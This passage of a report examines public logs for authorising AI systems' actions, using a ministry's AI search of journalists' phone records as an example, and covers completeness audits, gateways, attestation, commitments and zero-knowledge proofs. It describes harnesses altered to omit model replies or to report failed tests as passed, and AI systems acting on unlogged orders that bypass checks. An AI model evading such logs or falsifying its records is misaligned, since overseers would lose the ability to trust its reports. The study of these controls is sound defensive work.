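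Beshane's two rows reflect a choice that the designers of every log face: whether to send a receipt before or after saving the entry to disk. Sending it before is over a hundred times faster, but a crash between the two steps would destroy the entry and leave only the receipt. An authorization log should save the entry first. Even at 242 entries per second, one computer could record about 21 million orders a day, and the ministry needs 215. Logging all 500,000 prompts would take about 17 entries per second during working hours, which the slower systems could easily handle.

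The extra storage is also modest. Bindschaedler and colleagues' records take 512 bytes each, compared with 272 for plain ones. The researchers also tested whether tampering could be detected by editing, deleting and reordering entries at ten places in a log of 10,000. When each entry contained only a hash of the one before, edits and deletions of the last entry went undetected because no later entry contained its hash. Adding Merkle trees made these changes detectable.

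However, no check of a single log could reveal a split view. Split views were detected only by publishing the tree's root on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 records on a cheap network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum network. In the design above, witnesses would detect split views instead.

These figures come from the builders' own tests, mostly on one machine with artificial workloads. Beshane admits to rebuilding the system because the released software could not reproduce the performance claims published with the first version. Seyedkazemi Ardebili ran the largest test, on 314 machines in ten regions. The system lost no records, but adding load did not raise its speed. In a separate test, it captured all the expected model and tool calls but only about 65% of the kinds of evidence the scenarios required.

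The bigger limitation is that most of these systems record what an agent did, for its owner or operator. They could prove that an AI system had searched 40 phone numbers on Monday. Some also have a field for a person's approval, but none publishes orders for outsiders to read. Racioppi's mandates are the closest to signed official orders, but that system is still under construction and has no measurements yet. Its planned tests include whether the gateway adds less than 5% to the time a typical action takes.

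### Where orders differ from certificates

Certificates have a standard format and contain one simple claim, that an authority has permission to certify a key for a website. The website's owner can tell whether this is true. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, a guide from an open-source project for building such logs, generalises from this case. Someone makes a claim, someone else acts on it, a verifier can discover that it is false, and an arbiter can respond. It must be possible to disprove the claim, and readers must be able to identify it from the signed statement alone.

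An official's order does not fit this model as neatly, because it makes several claims at once. Trillian's advice for such cases is to find verifiers for every part. For the ministry's order, they would be:

- **The official really gave this order.** The official can check, just as a website's owner can. The log would work about as well against a stolen key as it does for certificates.
- **The official's role allows it.** Anyone can check this against a published list of roles and powers.
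- **A judge approved it.** The judge or the court clerk can check.
- **The facts justify it.** This requires the investigation file and a legal judgment, and two judges may disagree.

If a judge is misled into approving the search, only the last claim is false. The claims in Google TrustFabric's *The Claimant Model*, a set of design questions for software logs, also vary in how hard they are to check. A phone can detect a duplicate version number by itself, and the manufacturer can recognise an update it did not make, but finding malicious code in an update takes a security firm. The firm can examine the whole update, whereas the public would see only that the ministry had searched 40 numbers in a leak inquiry.

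Racioppi accepts the same limit for mandates, which constrain "authority, not judgment". A gateway can enforce an order's scope but can't assess whether the order was a good idea.

Trillian also distinguishes between verifying a claim before acting on it and acting first and verifying later, as browsers do. The case for verifying first is stronger when the stakes are higher. A log of authorizations could use both approaches. The gateway might allow a routine search of company records immediately and leave monitors to check it later, but require a judge's signature before any search of a journalist's phone records. To apply that rule, the gateway would need a list of journalists' phone numbers, which would itself be dangerous to keep.

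A log of AI authorizations also lacks an independent arbiter. When a certificate authority issues false certificates, browser makers, who don't work for the authority, can stop trusting it. A monitor who finds the ministry's order needs someone similarly independent who can withdraw the official's key. If only the minister can withdraw it, and the minister wanted the search, the official will keep a working key.

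## Could an AI system act on an order that was never logged?

An AI system could act on an order that was never logged unless something outside the log prevents it. Suppose the official in the ministry example never logs the order for the journalists' phone records, and the AI system searches them anyway. Every inclusion and consistency proof still works, and witnesses countersign the next checkpoint as usual.

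If an AI system acts on an order that was never logged, the log is no longer complete, because it doesn't contain every order acted on. It still has integrity, since nobody altered the entries it does contain. Hashes can't reveal the missing order, because an entry that nobody wrote has no hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly state that their recorder does not aim for completeness. *Auditable Agents* (2026), a framework for rating records of AI agents, gives one score for the share of relevant actions recorded and another for the integrity of the evidence.

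### Records that look complete

A valid hash chain doesn't prove that a record is complete. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses, the programs that run AI agents and record what happened. In 14 runs they made a harness leave the AI model's reply out of its record, and in 14 others they made it add a sentence the model had never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified in all 28 runs.

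Records can also lose content by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used harness that the researchers ran unmodified, omitted tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 runs. For example, when a model's reply contained several tool calls, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection.

Dai and colleagues asked an AI examiner whether each record was faithful. It doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones, so careful reading didn't reliably reveal the omissions. Anyone who reads only a public authorization log would have the same trouble spotting a missing order.

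### When is a claim about an AI agent checkable?

Zhao calls a claim about an AI agent auditable if someone has fixed four things before looking at the evidence. The table lists these four things for Zhao's hypothetical firm, which promises that a person approves every external email, and for the ministry.

| What must be fixed | The firm's emails | The ministry's searches |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and version | P-7, version 3: a signed-in person approves the recipient and attachment before the agent sends an external email | Every search of phone records falls within an order logged beforehand |
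| Actions and period | External emails with attachments that the agent sent in March 2026 | The records search agent's searches in March |
| Records and who writes them | The agent's log, the permission server's log and the mail gateway's log | The public log and the phone-records service's own list of searches |
| Decision rule | Match every delivery to a permission | Match every search to an order |

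An auditor can then reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records show even one violation. It is *supported* only if evidence shows that the records captured every relevant action and that each action followed the policy. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

In Zhao's example, one email clearly follows the policy. A person approved it at 10:02:11, and the mail gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. The email to the press address had no formal permission. That one email contradicts the claim for the whole of March, if the permission server's log is complete.

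For another email, the server's log for the relevant hour was lost in a storage migration. Zhao calls this email undecidable because a permission may have existed, though the loss of the log is a separate failing.

The last email is the most relevant to unlogged orders. The agent's log passes its hash and signature checks and lists three emails, but the mail gateway delivered four from the agent's account. No permission covers the extra email. Zhao still calls the case undecidable because a person could have used the same account. The phone-records service should therefore record which AI system made each search. Otherwise, the ministry could blame an unlogged search on a staff member.

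### Why the ministry's own log cannot clear it

Zhao also proves that some claims cannot be supported from the audited party's records alone. Imagine two possible histories of March. In one, the ministry ran three searches and logged an order for each. In the other, it ran the same three and also searched the journalists' records without logging anything. If *L₁* and *L₂* are the ministry's logs in the two histories, and *V* is the auditor's verdict, then:

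*L₁* = *L₂*, so *V(L₁)* = *V(L₂)*

An auditor who reads only the ministry's log has to answer "undecidable", because "contradicted" would be wrong in the first history and "supported" would be wrong in the second.

Supporting a claim of this kind therefore requires three things. Someone other than the ministry must have evidence that would reveal any unrecorded search. Approvals must be bound to the details of each action, because an approval for "a phone search" would look the same if the judge had approved 40 different numbers. Completeness must be tested separately, because signatures, hash chains and even outside checkpoints of the ministry's entries are identical in both histories.

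Outsiders may be able to prove that the ministry broke the rule in March, even if they could never prove that it kept the rule. Proving a violation takes much less evidence, because they need only one genuine search and a complete log of orders in which no order covers that search.

The proofs assume that the audited party may leave actions out of its records but never invents any, that independent record keepers accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot change what they write. They also assume that an approval under a signed-in account came from the account's holder, which rules out a stolen key, one of the main forms of valid-key misuse. If these assumptions fail, claims become even harder to support and contradictions become less certain. The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Zhao created the email case as a teaching example and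 did not test the method on a real agent.

The assumption most likely to fail in government is that the parties act independently. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match reality, and they consider what happens when police or a phone company cheat in their system for secret court orders. The company can tell the judge if the police send it a different request from the one they logged, and the police can report the company if it fails to log what it handed over. But if the two collude, they can log nothing or log a consistent false story, and the system cannot detect it.

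### Refusal by the gateway

The most direct remedy is for the gateway that checks orders to refuse any order without proof that it was logged, as browsers refuse unlogged certificates. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar design, in which every decision produces an evidence record that is "complete by construction". The records can be complete for decisions the system makes, but a search that reaches the data by another route leaves no record, because the system never makes a decision about it.

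The gateway therefore has to be the only route. The phone-records service could accept requests only from the gateway, and the AI system's computers could have no other network connection. Dai and colleagues confined 84 of their runs in this way, with a logging program as the only exit, and no outside connection succeeded in any of them.

Most organisations also want an override for emergencies and repairs. Whoever controls the override can run an unlogged search, so someone else should keep the record of its use.

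### Comparing the log with somebody else's records

The phone-records service can list every search it answers, and an auditor can compare that list with the log to find searches without a logged order and logged orders without a search. A logged order without a search may only mean that the official changed their mind, but it could also mean that the search took place somewhere else.

Dai and colleagues tested this kind of comparison on short coding tasks. They kept a second record, outside the harness, of the messages it exchanged with the model and the processes it started. Using rules fixed in advance, they found 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 unaltered records. They also made a harness report a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record. The second record's message log contained the same false result, but its list of processes showed the real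 one in all 11 cases. For the ministry, this suggests keeping the second record where the data is, because a record of what people told the AI system could include any lies they told it.

Numbering events makes omissions easier to see. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which independent recorders number every event on each channel they watch, so a missing event leaves a gap. If the phone-records service numbered each search as it happened, the search would have a number even if the ministry had not logged an order. The guarantee covers only the channels being watched. The paper adds that no one can defeat a dishonest recorder from within one organisation, and that the only way to expose it is to compare records across organisations.

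Mismatches between two sets of records can have innocent explanations, as US wiretap statistics show. Judges and prosecutors both report wiretaps to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. According to its *Wiretap Report 2025*, 329 of the 1,735 wiretaps that judges reported for 2025 (19%) had no matching data from prosecutors. Innocent explanations include late or incomplete forms and delays to protect continuing investigations. An auditor who treated every mismatch as misconduct would soon lose credibility. Setting a deadline for explaining mismatches would help.

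Lenich's forged wiretaps in Brooklyn would appear in the phone companies' internal records, but probably not in the reports that the companies or the courts publish. Gidari (2016), in *Wiretap Numbers Still Don't Add Up*, compared the totals in those reports and found that the four largest carriers reported 11,633 wiretaps in 2015, while the courts reported 4,148. The carriers may have been counting differently, although Gidari found none of the suggested explanations convincing. Lenich's 24 orders would be too few to notice in a gap of nearly 7,500, so auditors need to match individual orders instead of comparing totals.

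### Estimating what every record missed

If several records are incomplete, statisticians can estimate how many actions are missing from all of them. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting wild animals. Suppose one record contains 60 searches, another contains 50, and 40 searches appear in both. The second record caught 40 of the first one's 60, or two thirds. If it caught two thirds of all searches, then there were:

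60 × 50 / 40 = 75 searches

The two records together contain 70 different searches, so about five are missing from both.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a more elaborate version of this method on AI agents' actions by replaying recorded sessions while deliberately interrupting the logging. The estimated range for the number of unlogged actions contained the true number in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 planned runs broke the study's timing or other integrity rules. If those runs are counted as failures, the results don't establish that the method meets its 90% target.

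The method assumes that an independent record is as likely to show the actions missing from other records as it is to show any other action. In a simulation where losses were only a fifth higher among actions the independent record could not show, the method's range contained the true number just 19% of the time, and the output gave no warning. A ministry hiding a search would try to keep it out of every record, which violates the assumption completely. Theodoro's method is therefore promising for estimating accidental losses, but a low estimate is not good evidence that nobody concealed anything.

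### Attestation

Hardware attestation lets the phone-records service check which program is asking for data. A protected chip in the gateway's computer hashes the program, *p*. The service sends a fresh random number, *r*, and the chip signs both with its secret key, *k*:

attestation = Sign(*k*, *H(p)*, *r*)

The service compares *H(p)* with the published hash of the approved gateway. If someone has removed the check for log proofs, the hashes differ and the service refuses the request. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old attestation. Apple's devices make a comparable check before sending data to the company's AI servers. Sardianos and colleagues propose keeping their recorders' signing keys in protected hardware.

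Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it works properly. An approved gateway may have a bug that lets some orders through unlogged. The hash covers the gateway's settings only if the designers included them. The service must also trust the chip's maker and whoever has physical access to the machine. Publishing the program's code would let outsiders look for bugs.

A computer outside the scheme doesn't have to attest to anything. Attestation is useful mainly when the holder of something valuable, such as phone records, refuses to hand it over without an attestation.

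### Legal consequences

Legislators could make the results of an unlogged order inadmissible in court. Frankle and colleagues rely on a similar rule to deal with collusion, under which the judge should check that the proper documentation is on the log when prosecutors present data as evidence. Police who hope for a conviction then have a strong reason to log a search.

It would do little to help the journalists, because the minister may only want to know who talked to the press. The minister could then move that person to a worse job without anyone presenting the phone records in court.

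Making unlogged orders void would go further, much as unpublished US regulations generally cannot bind people who don't know about them. A company or official who carried out a void order could lose the legal protection of a valid one, so they would have a reason to check the log first. The order being void could also help the demoted source challenge the decision, but the source would have to find out about the search.

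Strict rules would sometimes punish honest mistakes. If a network failure prevented police from logging an urgent search for a kidnapped child, few judges would want to discard the evidence. The law could allow late entries within a few hours, as long as the log showed when the order was given and when it was entered. Longer grace periods would give officials time to see what a search had found before deciding whether to log the order.

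### What a complete log would still miss

Even if every search matched a logged order, the orders might be too vague to judge. An entry that read "communications data, as required" would count as a logged order, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. Zhao's requirement to bind approvals to details helps with this. If an order does not specify the phone numbers, at least through a cryptographic commitment, the auditor should treat the search as unauthorized.

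A minister could also tell an official in person to find out who has been talking to the press. The official then enters an order for a leak inquiry, with the 40 numbers and a plausible legal basis. The log contains the exact order the AI system received, but not the minister's instruction, which no gateway could detect because it was given in conversation. Investigators would have to question the official, whose role the log entry does identify.

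Some AI systems will be outside the scheme. If the ministry already has its own copy of the phone records, an AI system running on the ministry's computers can search them without contacting the phone-records service. Bulk copying should therefore require a logged order too. Sardianos and colleagues also propose that, before a system starts work, organisations publish a signed list of the channels they monitor and those they know they don't. A court could use the list to distinguish evidence that had gone missing from evidence that nobody had promised to collect. A ministry could leave a system off the list, but it would then have signed a false statement.

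### Who should control the gateway?

If the ministry runs the gateway and also keeps the list of searches, others have to trust that the list is complete, because the ministry's administrators could turn off the check without leaving a record.

The AI company could run the checks instead. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes classified work that runs on cloud servers and involves security-cleared OpenAI staff. Under the agreement, OpenAI runs the safety software and keeps "full discretion" over it. This software does not check orders against a public log, but the arrangement shows that a military customer can accept checks it does not run. An AI company is still a weak choice to run the checks alone, because it depends on the government for business and may fear retaliation. In the same statement, OpenAI opposes designating its competitor Anthropic, which had not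 reached a similar deal, a "supply chain risk". An AI company also cannot see searches that the ministry runs with another company's AI.

The organisation that holds the data is better placed, since anyone searching the original records has to go through it. The US Treasury's searches of international bank messages for terrorist financing are a partial precedent. Under an agreement with the EU, independent overseers can question and block searches. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) also mentions an overseer from the EU and an auditor employed by the company that supplies the data. The EU's reviewers chose a random sample of searches to check.

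For the ministry's AI system, the phone companies or an independent records agency should run the gateway, and the court service or national audit office should keep its own copy of the search list. A cover-up would then require at least two organisations to collude. Neither organisation should depend on the minister for its budget or its leaders' jobs. Nobody whose orders the gateway checks should be able to change it, switch it off or edit its records.

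## How can a log record a secret order without revealing it?

Publishing the 40 phone numbers would warn the suspects in an honest leak inquiry, but leaving them out would let the ministry invent a more respectable list afterwards. A cryptographic commitment avoids both problems. The ministry publishes a value that reveals nothing about the list now, but only the original list will match it later.

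### How a commitment works

The Pedersen commitment, a common type, combines the message with a random number:

*c* = *g*ᵐ × *h*ʳ

Here *m* is the message written as a number, *r* is a random number that the ministry keeps secret, and *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers. After multiplying, the ministry divides by a fixed prime number and publishes the remainder, *c*.

Take 23 as the prime, with *g* = 2 and *h* = 3. To commit to the message 5, the ministry picks *r* = 7:

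2⁵ × 3⁷ = 69,984, which leaves a remainder of 18

An outsider who sees 18 can't tell that the message was 5, because the message 6 with *r* = 0 gives the same value:

2⁶ × 3⁰ = 64, which also leaves 18

The message 1 with *r* = 2 also gives 18. This small system has 11 possible messages, from 0 to 10, and each of them gives 18 for exactly one value of *r*. Since the ministry picked *r* at random, 18 is equally likely for every message, so even someone with unlimited computing power could not use it to narrow down the possible messages. Cryptographers call this perfect hiding. Frankle and colleagues recommend it where a leak could be catastrophic, as in national security.

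To open the commitment, the ministry reveals 5 and 7, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

With numbers this small, the ministry could cheat by committing to 5 and later claiming that the message was 6. But anyone who knows two ways to open the same commitment can work out which power of *g* equals *h*. In the example, that is the eighth power, because 2⁸ = 256 leaves a remainder of 3. When the prime is hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find that power, so the ministry can't find a second message that fits.

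This protection fails if the ministry chooses *h* itself, because it could raise *g* to a secret power and remember which one. The log's designers should generate *h* by a public method so that nobody knows the power. A powerful quantum computer could also find the power. This would let the ministry open an old commitment to a false message, which matters for orders that stay secret for decades, but it would not expose old messages.

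### Why a plain hash is unsafe

An ordinary hash also fixes a document, but outsiders can test guesses against it. A ten-digit phone number has only ten billion possible values, and a good graphics card can hash all of them in seconds. A list of 40 numbers is far harder to guess blindly, but anyone who suspected the ministry was searching a particular newsroom could hash its staff phone list and compare the result with the logged hash.

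Adding a long random value to the document before hashing it prevents outsiders from guessing the document and checking the guess against the published hash, because they would have to guess the random value too. Frankle and colleagues used 256 random bits and SHA-256 in their prototype. The hiding depends on nobody breaking the hash function, so it isn't perfect, but it is good enough for most purposes.

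With either method, whoever seals an order has to keep the random number, because without it nobody can prove what the order contained. A ministry that wanted to hide an order could claim to have lost the number, so a court or auditor should hold a copy.

### Proofs about hidden orders

A commitment by itself shows only that the ministry has fixed some message. A zero-knowledge proof lets an outsider learn one stated fact about the message and nothing else. In *Verification Dilemmas in Law and the Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, Bamberger, Canetti and colleagues (2022) give the example of people proving they are adults without revealing their name or birthday.

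The Pedersen example can illustrate the idea. Suppose a judge approves a search of phone number 5 and publishes the commitment 18, using *r* = 7. The police then ask the phone company for number 5 and commit to their request with *r* = 4:

2⁵ × 3⁴ = 2,592, which leaves a remainder of 16

The public sees 18 and 16, which look unrelated. The police now publish the difference between the two random numbers, which is 3. Anyone can check that this difference links the commitments:

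16 × 3³ = 432, which leaves a remainder of 18

With real-sized numbers, the police could not find a difference that worked unless both commitments contained the same phone number. So the public learns that the police asked for what the judge approved, but not whose phone number it was. A full zero-knowledge proof would hide the difference as well. The police need the judge's random number to calculate the difference, so the judge includes it in the sealed order.

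General-purpose proofs can handle more complicated statements, such as "this order lasts no more than seven days and a judge signed it". They work for any rule that someone can write as a calculation.

### Totals that reveal no single figure

Multiparty computation lets the public learn a total without anyone learning the figures behind it. Suppose one court issued 12 secret orders and another issued 30. Each splits its figure into three random-looking shares and sends one to each of three appeals courts:

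| | Appeals court 1 | Appeals court 2 | Appeals court 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First court | 58 | 71 | −117 | 12 |
| Second court | −24 | 9 | 45 | 30 |
| Sum of shares | 34 | 80 | −72 | 42 |

Each appeals court publishes only the sum of its shares. The three sums add up to 42, but no appeals court has seen the 12 or the 30. Real systems use remainders here too, so that a single share reveals nothing. All three courts would have to collude to recover the original figures.

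The method adds up whatever figures people enter. A court has little reason to lie about how many orders it issued, but a ministry might falsely enter zero. A log for ministries should therefore also require proof that each figure matches the number of orders the ministry has committed to.

### The 2018 system

Frankle and colleagues combined these tools in a system for secret US court orders that require companies to hand over customers' data. Judges, law enforcement agencies and companies all post to one public append-only log.

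| Who posts | What the public can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | A commitment to the order and the date its seal ends | The order |
| Agency | A commitment to its data request and a proof that the request matches an order | The request |
| Company | A commitment to its response and a proof that it supplied only what the order covers | The data and the company's name |

The only detail a judge must publish is the date the seal ends. Judges could also post Smith's cover sheet, omitting any fields they thought might reveal too much to a careful criminal. Before handing over any data, the company checks the judge's signature and confirms that the agency has logged a matching request.

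An agency can prove that a request matches an order either by identifying the order or by showing only that the request matches one of, say, the last 1,000 orders. Identifying the order may also show the public which judge signed it and when. The second method hides more, but outsiders can't tell whether the agency has used one old order to support dozens of requests.

The design assumes that courts follow the rules, although judges may forget to lift seals and court staff may be curious about other courts' cases. Agencies and companies may cheat, for example by altering an order or handing over too much data. The designers also expect criminals to read the log.

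The assumption about courts is reasonable for US surveillance orders, but it makes the system harder to apply to AI. An official who orders an AI system to search phone records would play the agency's role, and may be the person misusing a key. If the law doesn't require a judge's approval, the log has no trustworthy first entry to check the official's order against.

### How fast is it?

The researchers first tested a simple program that adds up the courts' figures and relies on two organisations not colluding. It took just under 75 seconds with 400 parties. They estimated that it would take about three minutes for the whole federal judiciary, which has roughly 900 judges.

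They then tested software that can also compute statistics such as how many courts issued more than ten orders for Google's data. When all the judges took part equally, adding up figures from 300 of them took nearly eight minutes. In a hierarchical version, each judge sends shares to the 12 regional appeals courts, which do the rest of the computation. This version handled 1,000 judges in under 20 seconds. It also lets judges go offline once they have sent their shares, whereas in the first version a single absent judge stops the computation.

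Questions with a threshold, like the one about Google, remained much slower, taking tens of minutes for about 250 judges even in the hierarchical version. All these tests ran on one computer with random data, and the timing of the hierarchical version started only after the shares had arrived, so a real network would be slower. These delays hardly matter for statistics that courts publish once or twice a year.

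The proofs are quick to check:

| What the proof shows | Time to verify |
|---|---|
| Whoever posted a commitment knows its contents and could open it | A few milliseconds |
| Two commitments have the same contents | A few milliseconds |
| A commitment matches one of 100 others | 40 milliseconds |
| A commitment matches one of 1,000 others | 338 milliseconds |

Each proof is 287 bytes. Creating one takes from a few seconds to a couple of minutes, depending on the length of the message and the size of the crowd. At two minutes each, one computer could produce proofs for the ministry's 200 daily high-consequence orders in under seven hours.

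Setting up these proofs requires secret random numbers that someone must then destroy, because anyone who kept them could "prove" false statements. Frankle and colleagues suggest that several institutions, such as the Supreme Court and bodies from other branches of government, generate the numbers together. The setup is then safe as long as at least one participant is honest.

Newer types of proof can avoid this step. Gopalakrishna (2026) used one in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* to show that a customer's hidden order was below a spending limit. The proof took 6.2 milliseconds to create and 1.0 to verify on one ordinary cloud processor. Proving this is simpler than proving a match with one of 1,000 court orders, so the times aren't directly comparable. But the ministry could use the same kind of proof to show that an order lasted no more than seven days.

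### Opening a sealed entry on time

If the ministry seals its order of 1 March for 180 days, the seal ends on 28 August. The commitment opens only if someone then asks for the order and its holder reveals the text and the random number. According to MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where the 2018 system originated, a refusal would become known.

A ministry with something to hide may be willing to publicly refuse to reveal an order. A stronger design would encrypt a copy of the order and divide the key among several trustees, such as a court, an auditor and a university. *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)* (2023) describes a method called transparent decryption, in which trustees use their parts of the key only if the request to decrypt is in a public log. For sealed orders, the trustees could also wait until the seal ended. The ministry could not block the decryption,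 and anyone who decrypted the copy early would leave a record in the log unless enough trustees colluded.

Each extension of a seal should give a reason. An order that the ministry had resealed five times would then stand out.

Some details should stay hidden even after the seal ends. Publishing all 40 numbers on 28 August would expose the journalists, and perhaps their sources, a second time. *Seldom* (2024), a design for an anonymity network that can unmask suspects, never puts a user's identity in its public record. After a delay, the public learns only of each unmasking request, the reason given for it and whether it succeeded. The ministry could similarly make a separate commitment for each phone number and open it only to that phone's owner.

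Using a separate commitment for each number would also prevent an official from lying about the size of the search. With a single commitment, the official could commit to a list of 4,000 numbers and label it "40 numbers". In *Harm reduction for cryptographic backdoors*, Kleppmann (2021) proposed a public log of orders to intercept encrypted messages in which each entry can target only one device, so mass surveillance would produce a conspicuously large number of entries.

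### An enforcer between police and companies

A year after the 2018 system, *SAMPL*, by Panwar, Vishwanathan and colleagues, proposed an alternative that places an independent body, the Enforcer, between the agency and the company. The paper suggests giving this job to a watchdog such as the US Justice Department's inspector general. Every request and response passes through the Enforcer, which sees the dates, the encrypted messages and a stand-in for the customer's name. It checks that they fall within the judge's order, blocks anything that doesn't, and logs a signed confirmation of the rest.

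Panwar and colleagues criticize the earlier system for relying on agencies and companies to log their own actions, and on companies to report dishonest agencies even though they may fear retaliation. This is a serious weakness. They also object that the proofs show only that an agency or company knows about a court order, not that it is complying. That is too harsh, because one proof shows that the agency requested the same account the judge approved. But the 2018 prototype did not test whether a company had handed over too many emails from that account. SAMPL's Enforcer checks this by date.

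SAMPL assumes that the Enforcer is honest and that the agency and company don't bypass it. The second assumption can fail even when the people involved think they are doing the right thing. Panwar and colleagues cite an official report that phone company employees had given the FBI customers' records in response to spoken requests and emails, without any legal process, because they believed the requests concerned major terrorism investigations.

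The Enforcer needs little computing time. In a test on four desktop computers with invented data, it took 2.2 seconds to check the identity proofs for 30 people over 50 days of surveillance.

A checking gateway for an AI system would already be in the Enforcer's position. If it used stand-in names, as SAMPL does, the gateway could compare a search with an order without learning whose phones were involved, so an intruder who broke into it would find much less.

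### When the rules are secret too

Both systems assume that the public knows the rules. Goldwasser and Park (2017), in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, cover cases where the rules are also classified, as some US national security rules are. In their scheme, an agency publicly proves that its records obey the rules without revealing either. Nobody can backdate a record, and the agency has to account for any deletion.

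Suppose the ministry has a classified rule on when it may search journalists' phone records. It could commit to the rule in January and attach a proof to each later order showing that the order fits the rule. The public would learn that the ministry had not rewritten the rule in March to suit one search. Bamberger and colleagues quote legal scholars who see this as a way to distinguish a fixed policy from an official's "arbitrary whim".

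The weakness is that the hidden rule may be terrible. If it allowed the minister to search anyone, every search order from the minister would come with a valid proof. Someone outside the ministry, such as a judge or a parliamentary committee, would still have to read the rule.

### Has anyone adopted these systems?

No court or agency appears to use any of these systems. In 2018 MIT CSAIL reported that the team was exploring a prototype with federal judges, and Smith, whose cover sheet inspired the work, hoped court administrators would embrace it. But MIT's project page for *AUDIT* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) lists no deployment. *An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (2024), which examines secret FBI demands for customer records, still describes cryptographic accountability as a new idea that Congress might write into law. SAMPL's inventors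 received a US patent, *Scalable auditability of monitoring*, in April 2025, but a patent doesn't show that anyone is using the system.

*Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer, 2021) describes an encrypted messaging system in which the police cannot use a warrant to decrypt messages until they publish a proof that it obeys agreed limits, such as a maximum number of targets. This is stronger than a log that merely records warrants, but it works well only for messages sent after the warrant takes effect. Green and colleagues prove that reaching older messages would require an advanced form of encryption that unlocks data only for someone who can prove a stated fact, in this case that the warrant is public. The ministry wants old phone records, so it would face this harder problem.

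*Using Zero-Knowledge to Reconcile Law Enforcement Secrecy and Fair Trial Rights* (Bitan, Canetti and colleagues, 2022) presents a proof of concept that would let a defendant's expert verify claims about secret police software without seeing the software.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a prototype that proves an AI agent's request satisfies a policy while keeping some of the supporting details private. It does not yet cover the circumstances of a request, such as how risky the situation is. Proofs for orders that pass through several agents are further from being ready. Surapani and colleagues note that each step may have a different issuer and narrower limits, and that permissions written in words don't reduce to number ranges. They call for research into what such proofs could cover and what overhead they would add.

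### The ministry's order in a sealed log

How much these tools would help in the ministry's case depends on what approval the law requires. If a judge must approve every search in advance and no judge has approved this one, the official can't produce a proof that the order matches a judge's order, so the gateway would block it.

Under the urgent procedure, the official could prove that the order met the formal conditions for an urgent search. The deadline for a judge's approval would not be sealed, so monitors could still notice if it was missed.

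If the official had misled a judge into approving the search, every proof would still verify. The public would see an approved leak inquiry covering 40 phones, sealed until 28 August. Someone might wonder about the size of the search, but the journalists could not tell from the log that it covered them until the seal ended.

### What a sealed entry still reveals

The timing of a log entry can reveal too much about a secret order. If a newspaper publishes a leaked memo on Monday morning and the ministry logs a sealed order that afternoon, the source can guess what the order is for. Frankle and colleagues warn that in an area with little crime, a criminal gang might change its behaviour after learning only that a local judge had approved some surveillance.

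Kleppmann proposes publishing entries on a fixed schedule and filling the gaps with fake ones. Outsiders can't tell which entries are real, but an oversight board can, because it receives every warrant. If an order has to be in the log before a search can start, the official would have to wait for the next slot, so slots would need to be frequent enough for emergencies.

The log could instead publish its checkpoints immediately and the entries months later. The early checkpoints would prevent anyone from backdating an entry or changing it before publication. But outside monitors could not read the entries in the meantime, so named overseers would have to watch for missed deadlines.

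The number of orders is visible even when every entry is sealed. If a leak inquiries unit usually logs two orders a week and then logs 30, readers can tell that something has happened. Fake entries help here too, because they let a ministry overstate its activity but never understate it. They also make the public count much less useful, since they could hide a real surge. Frequent totals cause a similar problem. If phone searches rise by 40 the day after a leak, a reader can work out the size of the inquiry. Quarterly totals would reveal much less.

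**The issuer** may be the most revealing detail. If an order comes from the head of leak inquiries, readers can guess what it is about. A group signature proves that one of the 400 authorised officials signed an order without showing which one. Normally a designated authority can identify the signer later. Ring signatures are similar but have no such authority, so they are a poor choice for holding officials to account. Frankle and colleagues suggest both methods for judges, who could sign as "a court in this region" or even "a federal court".

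Group signatures would weaken two of the log's most useful checks. An official whose key was stolen could no longer spot orders they had never given, because no entry would show whose key had signed it. Monitors also could not total one office's orders to see whether it had split a large search into small ones. The authority that can identify signers could instead send each official a private list of the orders signed with their key, and count each office's orders itself. This would work well against key thieves, but it would shift much of the public's checking to a single overseer.

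A proof may reveal the length of a hidden order, which can be a clue to its contents. Padding every order to the same length is an easy fix.

### Formal rules and honest reasons

A proof can show that the ministry's order covers 40 numbers, lasts seven days and has a judge's signature, but not that the official honestly suspected a leak, because nobody can write a calculation that tests for honest suspicion. If the official invents a leak and enters it as the reason, the proof will still confirm that the order contains a permitted reason.

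Gopalakrishna describes a similar gap in commercial systems, where a proof applies to the value someone committed to, which may differ from the value in the original records. A trusted program that reads the records directly can narrow the gap for a bank balance, but not for a suspicion, because no database records which suspicions are genuine. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández add that a proof that a request was permitted does not show what the AI agent did next.

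Panwar and colleagues find the same limit with National Security Letters, which the FBI can issue without a judge. The Enforcer could confirm that a letter asked only for call records and not for the contents of calls, which the law forbids it to request. It could not check whether the national security reason was genuine, because the law leaves that decision to the FBI. In the ministry's case, the seal would end on 28 August, and the journalists' lawyers could then ask a court to compare the stated reason with the investigation file.

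## What could intelligence agencies and armed forces safely disclose?

Sealing an order hides its contents, but an intelligence agency or an army may also need to hide when it gave the order, how many it gave, or that it gave any at all. Most of them could still publish a daily checkpoint that always covers the same number of entries, plus a yearly total. These would reveal very little to an enemy, and the checkpoint would stop agencies and armies from secretly rewriting their records.

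### What an enemy could learn from hidden entries

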